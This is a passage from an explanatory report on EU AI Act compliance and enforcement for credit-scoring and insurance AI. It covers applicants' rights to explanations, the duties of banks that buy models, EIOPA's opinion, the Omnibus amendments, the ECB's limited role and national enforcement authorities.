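A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes foreseen in the original assessment generally do not count as substantial. A bank that expects to re-estimate the model's weights every quarter should therefore describe that process before launch, including the limits within which the weights may change.

### What a rejected applicant can demand

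An applicant whom this model rejects has rights under three laws. Under the AI Act, the bank must tell her that it is using a high-risk system to make or support the decision. If the decision significantly affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can also demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This Article 86 right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

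For consumer loans, other EU law mostly provides the right to an explanation that Article 86 of the AI Act would otherwise give. Member states have had to apply the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, since 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for human intervention. She can get an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, give her own view, and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision. The AI Act gives no right to a review. The directive does not cover mortgages, so Article 86 matters more to home buyers.

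The GDPR adds rights against decisions based solely on automated processing, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted them in two credit-scoring cases. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21, December 2023), a German credit bureau argued that it only calculated scores and that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation of the score, because the lender could not explain it and the bureau would not be required to.

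*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

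Such an explanation is easy to produce for a logistic scorecard. Suppose the bank rejects anyone whose probability of default is above 10%, and the model puts an applicant with three missed payments at 15%. Her odds of default are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. If each missed payment has a weight of 0.7, one fewer would roughly halve the odds to 0.09, a probability of about 8%. The bank can tell her that she would have qualified with two missed payments instead of three. With a neural network, the bank can change the inputs and run the model again, but many changes might reverse the decision, and the bank has to choose which to report.

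None of these laws entitles the applicant to the loan. If the bank put its model into service before December 2027 and has not significantly changed the design, she would have to rely only on the directive and the GDPR, because the exemption for old systems covers the whole AI Act, including Article 86.

### If the bank buys the model instead

When the bank buys the model from a software company, that company is the provider and handles the conformity assessment, technical documentation and registration. It must also set up the full quality management system unless it is a regulated financial institution, because the relief depends on who the provider is. The company will presumably pass some of the cost on to the bank.

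The bank keeps the deployer's duties. It must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, keep the logs it controls, and inform applicants. It must still carry out the fundamental rights assessment, though in similar cases it can rely on one the provider has already made. It must also explain rejections by a model it did not build, so it should make sure the contract entitles it to the information it needs. If the supplier is a credit bureau that produces the score itself, the applicant may also have a claim against the bureau under *SCHUFA*.

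A bank that buys an AI system can become its provider without intending to. Under Article 25, this happens if the bank puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Retraining a purchased model on the bank's own customer data could be a substantial modification if the supplier did not plan for it. Using a general-purpose chatbot to assess loan applicants would be a change of purpose. The original supplier must normally give the new provider documentation, technical access and information about known failures, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignores such a term would have to prove that the system meets the Act's requirements, even though it may not be able to inspect how the underlying model works.

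### Insurers and EIOPA's opinion

The same relief applies to insurers, whose governance rules come mainly from Solvency II. Those rules require a risk management system, internal controls and an actuarial function that checks the data behind the insurer's reserves. As in banking, they exist mainly to keep the firm solvent. An insurer can hold ample reserves and still overcharge people with a particular illness, so insurers must also add an analysis of harm to individuals. The Consumer Credit Directive has no counterpart for life insurance, so a rejected applicant will depend more on Article 86 and the GDPR.

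Most insurance AI is not high-risk, and the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, has been most active on these systems. On 6 August 2025 it published an opinion on AI governance and risk management, addressed to national supervisors (EIOPA, 2025). The opinion covers AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, such as those used for motor insurance pricing and claims handling. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), it interprets existing rules, including Solvency II, DORA, the GDPR and the Insurance Distribution Directive (which governs how firms sell insurance), and adds no new ones. William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* notes that the opinion applies to intermediaries as well as insurers.

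Insurers are expected to judge how much risk each AI system poses and then choose proportionate measures on fairness, data, record-keeping, explainability, human oversight and security. The AI Act's high-risk requirements cover similar topics, so a motor insurer whose systems fall outside the high-risk category is still expected to address them. It has more freedom in how it does so, and does not have to complete a conformity assessment or registration.

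Insurance Europe objected that the draft covered too many areas and could confuse companies. It wanted separate expectations for customer-facing and internal tools, for providers and deployers, and for generative AI and older machine learning. The first distinction makes sense, because a claims chatbot can mislead a policyholder directly and an internal search tool usually cannot. The distinction between generative AI and older machine learning is less convincing as a measure of risk, because an older model that sets premiums can do more harm than a generative one that summarises meetings.

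### The power to switch off duplicate duties, and the missing guidelines

The Omnibus gave the Commission a stronger power to reduce duplication, but not for finance. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit particular AI Act duties where another EU law gives equal or better protection, and it must adopt the necessary delegated acts by 2 August 2027. The power covers only AI in products under the safety laws listed in Section A of Annex I, such as those on medical devices. Credit and insurance systems are high-risk because of Annex III, and no financial law is on the Annex I list. The Commission therefore could not use Article 2(13) to lift the Act's cybersecurity requirements for banks, even if DORA fully matched them.

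The ECB told the legislators in March 2026 that compliance with financial law might already address some of the Act's requirements. It again proposed closer coordination between authorities to deal with this overlap.

Commission guidelines could still clarify how the Act relates to financial law. Article 96(1)(e), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the Implementation of this Regulation*, requires the Commission to explain how the Act relates to the product safety laws in Annex I and to other relevant EU law, which includes financial law. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay*, reported that the Commission planned to issue the guidelines around the third quarter of 2026. He gave the GDPR and product safety, platform and copyright rules as examples of the laws they would cover, but did not mention finance.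 The AI Office was still drafting them at the end of January 2026, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

The Omnibus did not change Article 96(1)(e), but it added the deployer's duties in Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. The Commission may use those guidelines to settle whether a bank that follows the governance rules in financial law must still suspend a dangerous model and report it.

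## Who enforces the Act against banks and insurers

By default, the national authority that already supervises a bank or insurer also enforces the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems against it. Germany has assigned this role to BaFin, its financial supervisor, and Italy has divided it among three financial authorities. The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area but has no power to enforce the Act. For some systems based on general-purpose models, the Commission's AI Office enforces the Act instead of the national authorities, so different authorities can enforce it against a bank and the company that sold the bank a credit tool.

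### The default rule, phrase by phrase

The current text of Article 74(6), on the European Commission's *Article 74* page, applies to "high-risk AI systems", so by its wording it does not cover the Act's bans or a customer service chatbot that only has to disclose that it is AI. Member states decide who enforces the Act in those cases.

A financial supervisor enforces the Act only if a financial institution has "placed on the market, put into service, or used" the system. A bank therefore answers to its supervisor for scoring models it bought as well as those it built. A software company that sells scoring models does not answer to a financial supervisor, even if all its customers are banks.

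The institution must be "regulated by Union financial services law", but the Act does not define a financial institution. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland asked for a definition and suggested a list of relevant laws, like the Act's list for products. The Omnibus did not add a definition. Banks and life insurers clearly qualify. A consumer lender that takes no deposits probably does too, because Recital 158, which explains the rule, counts consumer credit law among the relevant financial laws.

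The "relevant national authority" for an institution's financial supervision enforces the Act. Some countries have one authority for the soundness of firms and another for their treatment of customers, and the article does not specify which one is meant. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 158* page lists laws on banking, insurance, consumer credit, mortgages and insurance distribution, and under the recital each authority is expected to act within its own competence. Both kinds of authority can therefore qualify.

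Finally, the system must be "in direct connection with the provision of those financial services". A bank's system for scoring loan applicants meets this condition. Its system for screening job applicants is also high-risk, but hiring is not a financial service, so another authority supervises it. It is less clear whether software that infers callers' emotions on a bank's helpline meets the condition. The connection seems direct if the caller is negotiating a loan, but weaker if the caller is complaining about a branch closure.

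### Choosing another authority

Article 74(7) lets a member state name a different authority "in appropriate circumstances", as long as it ensures coordination. The Act does not define these circumstances.

The main argument for the default, enforcement by financial supervisors, is that they already know the firms. Recital 158 allows them to include AI Act checks in their existing procedures, so a supervisor could review a credit-scoring model's documentation during an ordinary inspection of a bank's lending. The argument for choosing another authority is that a financial supervisor may care more about losses than about fairness. A general AI authority might notice discrimination sooner, but it would have to learn how lending works.

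### Powers and fines

The authority enforcing the Act has the powers of a product safety inspector under Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general market surveillance law. It can demand documents, inspect premises unannounced, open investigations on its own initiative and order a firm to end a breach. The AI Act also gives it full access to the provider's documentation and training, validation and testing data, where it needs them for its task. It can see the source code only if this is necessary to assess compliance and testing based on the data and documentation has proved insufficient.

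If a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, the authority can give the firm at most 15 working days to correct it. If the firm doesn't, the authority can restrict the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. In its opinion on the original proposal, the European Central Bank (2021) doubted that these measures would work for a model a bank builds for itself. The proposal defined a recall as returning the system to its provider, which makes little sense when the bank is the provider. The final definition also includes taking a system out of service and disabling its use. It still refers to systems "made available to deployers", but a supervisor now has a much better basis for ordering a bank to switch off its own model.

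Member states set the penalties within these maximum fines:

| Breach | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Using or selling a banned system | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Breaking the main duties of providers or deployers | €15 million or 3% |
| Giving an authority incorrect or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

The higher figure applies to large firms, so a bank with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for breaking its duties as a provider. The lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a lender with a turnover of €20 million would face at most €600,000. The Omnibus extended the lower figure to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps, except for breaches of the bans.

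The list of duties subject to the €15 million limit on fines leaves out the fundamental rights impact assessment and the applicant's right to an explanation. Member states must still set penalties for breaching these two duties, but they have more freedom to decide how large the penalties are. The omission is odd for credit and insurance, where both duties matter a great deal to the people affected.

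### Why the ECB is not an enforcer

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal gave bank supervisors a bigger role than the final Act does. It made the conformity assessment of banks' credit-scoring systems part of the supervisory review under Articles 97 to 101 of Directive 2013/36/EU, in which supervisors regularly examine a bank's risks, governance and capital. In a recital, the Commission also called on member states to designate financial supervisors as enforcers, "including where applicable the European Central Bank".

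The ECB objected in its 2021 opinion that the EU treaties allow it to supervise banks only for prudential purposes, meaning their soundness and the stability of the financial system, whereas market surveillance protects the people whom an AI system might harm. Many parts of the conformity assessment, such as checks for biased outputs, had little to do with soundness. Timing was also a problem, because the conformity assessment comes before an AI system is launched, while the supervisory review examines what a bank is already doing.

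The ECB asked the legislators to make clear that it was not a market surveillance authority and suggested that they consider an independent EU authority for AI. The ECB saw advantages in giving the job to national bank supervisors, which could use their existing expertise.

The final Act largely follows this advice. The 2021 rule referred to the "relevant authority" for financial supervision, while Article 74(6) refers to the "relevant national authority", which excludes the ECB. Banks now assess their own scoring systems, and the supervisory review has no formal part in this. Recital 158 mentions the ECB only as a recipient of information.

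In its March 2026 opinion on the draft Omnibus, the European Central Bank repeated that conformity assessment, the identification of breaches and enforcement were outside its mandate. It worried that banks might think otherwise, because complying with some financial governance rules counts as complying with the AI Act. The ECB checks whether a large bank follows those rules, but it does so to protect the bank's soundness, and its approval does not bind the market surveillance authority.

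### Information that flows one way

National authorities that enforce the AI Act against banks under the European Central Bank's (ECB's) supervisory system should report anything of potential prudential interest to the ECB without delay. The Act has no matching provision for the ECB to share its own findings. The ECB explained that secrecy rules let it share confidential supervisory information only where EU law expressly permits this. Article 74 does not expressly permit it, and Article 78, on confidentiality, does not list the ECB among the authorities that may exchange information.

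Suppose the ECB finds that a large German bank has poor internal controls over its scoring models. If those controls breach financial law, the bank can no longer rely on them to meet the AI Act's quality management duty, so BaFin needs to know about the finding. Some of BaFin's staff may already know, because they also help the ECB supervise large banks, but it is unclear whether they are allowed to use the information to enforce the AI Act. If not, BaFin might have to investigate the same controls again.

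The ECB proposed letting prudential supervisors share confidential information with market surveillance authorities when it was relevant to their work. It also proposed changing "should report" to "shall report" and sending the reports to national banking supervisors as well. Receiving the reports would matter most to the banking supervisor in a country that gave enforcement to a non-financial authority under Article 74(7), since it would otherwise depend on informal contact.

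Its other requests included a statement that the AI Act leaves prudential powers intact, and an express right for the three European financial authorities (for banking, insurance and securities markets) to contribute to guidelines on the Act. The Omnibus contains none of these amendments and leaves Articles 74 and 78 unchanged. The Commission can still consult these authorities voluntarily. The secrecy problem is more serious, because authorities that are willing to share information still need legal permission to do so.

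The Omnibus improved information sharing with equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights. Under the amended Article 77, they can request documents from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer if necessary. For example, an equality body investigating a bank's lending can get the technical file on the bank's scoring model from BaFin. However, BaFin has no clear right to the ECB's findings on the same model.

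### When the AI Office takes over

The EU now has its own AI authority, the AI Office, though it is not quite the independent one the ECB suggested. Under the amended Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises an AI system based on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both. Systems "provided by" financial institutions that fall under Article 74(6) are an exception. AKOS's *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that national authorities supervise the exceptions.

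If a technology company trains a large language model, builds a credit assessment tool on it and sells the tool to a German bank, the AI Office supervises the company because it provides both the model and the tool and is not a financial institution. The bank remains under national supervision, in this case by BaFin, because it is a deployer outside the company's group.

Suppose the tool rejects too many older applicants. BaFin can check whether the bank followed the instructions, used suitable input data and had competent staff overseeing the tool. If the cause is the tool's design or training data, BaFin must send the AI Office a reasoned request through Germany's single point of contact. The AI Office would then have up to four months to say whether it intends to act. In the meantime, BaFin can enforce the bank's own duties, but it cannot order the developer to redesign the tool.

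If the customer is a credit bureau that no EU financial law regulates, the AI Office still supervises the developer, but Article 74(6) does not apply to the bureau. Germany's general authority would supervise it instead. The results for different arrangements are:

| Arrangement | Who supervises the provider | Who supervises the user |
|---|---|---|
| Developer sells a bank a tool based on its own model | AI Office | Financial supervisor |
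| Developer sells the same tool to an unregulated credit bureau | AI Office | General national authority |
| Bank builds a tool on another company's model | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| Bank builds a tool on a model it trained itself | Financial supervisor | Financial supervisor |
| Unregulated bureau sells a bank an ordinary scoring model | General national authority | Financial supervisor |

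The exception for financial institutions changes the result only in the fourth case. In the third case, the AI Office supervises the general-purpose model but not the bank's tool, because unrelated companies developed the model and the tool. Few banks train general-purpose models, so the exception will rarely matter for now.

The exception could also fail to cover a bank if an unregulated technology company in its group trains the model and provides the tool to the bank, because the provider would not be a financial institution. On the wording of Article 75(1), the AI Office would then supervise both companies, since its power extends to deployers in the provider's group. This fits poorly with the aim of leaving finance to sectoral supervisors, and a court might interpret the exception more broadly.

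The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms, and this power has no exception for financial institutions. If a bank's instant credit check were part of a large shopping site, the AI Office and the bank's national supervisor could each argue that they had jurisdiction. The outcome would depend largely on whether the check was integrated into the platform or merely linked to it.

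### What countries have chosen

The following five countries have either chosen a financial supervisor or received proposals to do so:

| Country | Authority for finance | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | BaFin | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Italy | Bank of Italy, Consob (securities) and Ivass (insurance) | Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025 |
| Ireland | Central Bank of Ireland | Regulations of 2025 |
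| Netherlands | AFM (conduct) and DNB (prudential) | Advice from two Dutch regulators, November 2024 |
| Sweden | Finansinspektionen | Proposal by a government inquiry, October 2025 |

The Dutch and Swedish entries are recommendations, and the laws that follow may differ. A lender in either country should check current national law to see who its enforcer is.

The Bundestag adopted Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, on 11 June 2026, and the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit, consented on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). The general enforcer is the federal network agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which also handles complaints and acts as the single point of contact (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

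The German law, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the country's law gazette, makes BaFin the AI Act enforcer for the financial sector, which it defines by listing 25 kinds of firm. The list resembles the one Ireland wanted at EU level and should reduce disputes within Germany, though other countries could define the sector differently. The law also puts BaFin in charge of enforcing the Act at German banks whose prudential supervisor is the ECB. Fiedler (2026), in *KI verlässt das Innovationslabor*, reports that BaFin plans to concentrate on AI systems that firms use directly for regulated services, rather than check every system at every financial firm.

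Italy's law expressly follows Article 74(6), and the country's national cybersecurity agency is the general market surveillance authority. Ireland has spread enforcement across many existing regulators. In February 2026 its government published the outline of a bill that would create a central AI office and set out enforcement powers and penalties. Sweden is outside the euro area and the ECB's supervisory system, so the provision on reporting to the ECB would not apply to Finansinspektionen's work on Swedish banks.

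### Chaos or cooperation?

At worst, having this many authorities could make supervision chaotic. A large German bank that buys a credit tool from an AI developer could deal with BaFin on the AI Act, the ECB on its soundness and a data protection authority on the GDPR, while the AI Office supervises the developer. If the bank also lends through a branch in Italy, it may be unclear whether BaFin or the Bank of Italy should enforce the Act there. A bank's home country is mainly responsible for prudential supervision of its branches, but the country where a firm sells or uses a product is normally responsible for market surveillance.

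In its 2025 work on how the Act fits with banking law, the European Banking Authority planned to promote a common approach among supervisors and to encourage financial supervisors and other market surveillance authorities to work together. This should help where authorities differ only in how they interpret a rule. For example, two supervisors can agree on what evidence a bank needs to show that its data represent its applicants, and then accept the same file.

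Chaos seems too strong a word for what most firms will face. A small German bank with its own scoring model will deal mainly with BaFin for both banking law and the AI Act, which is the purpose of the default rule. The risk is greater for large banks that operate in several countries and buy their AI from outside. The high-risk duties start only in December 2027, so no authority has enforced them yet and neither prediction can be tested.

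Cooperation also has limits. The European Banking Authority cannot authorise the ECB to share confidential findings, though the EU legislators could do so with a short amendment like the one the ECB drafted. The European Banking Authority also cannot settle a real conflict between a prudential supervisor and a market surveillance authority over the same credit model, so a court may eventually have to decide whose aim takes priority.
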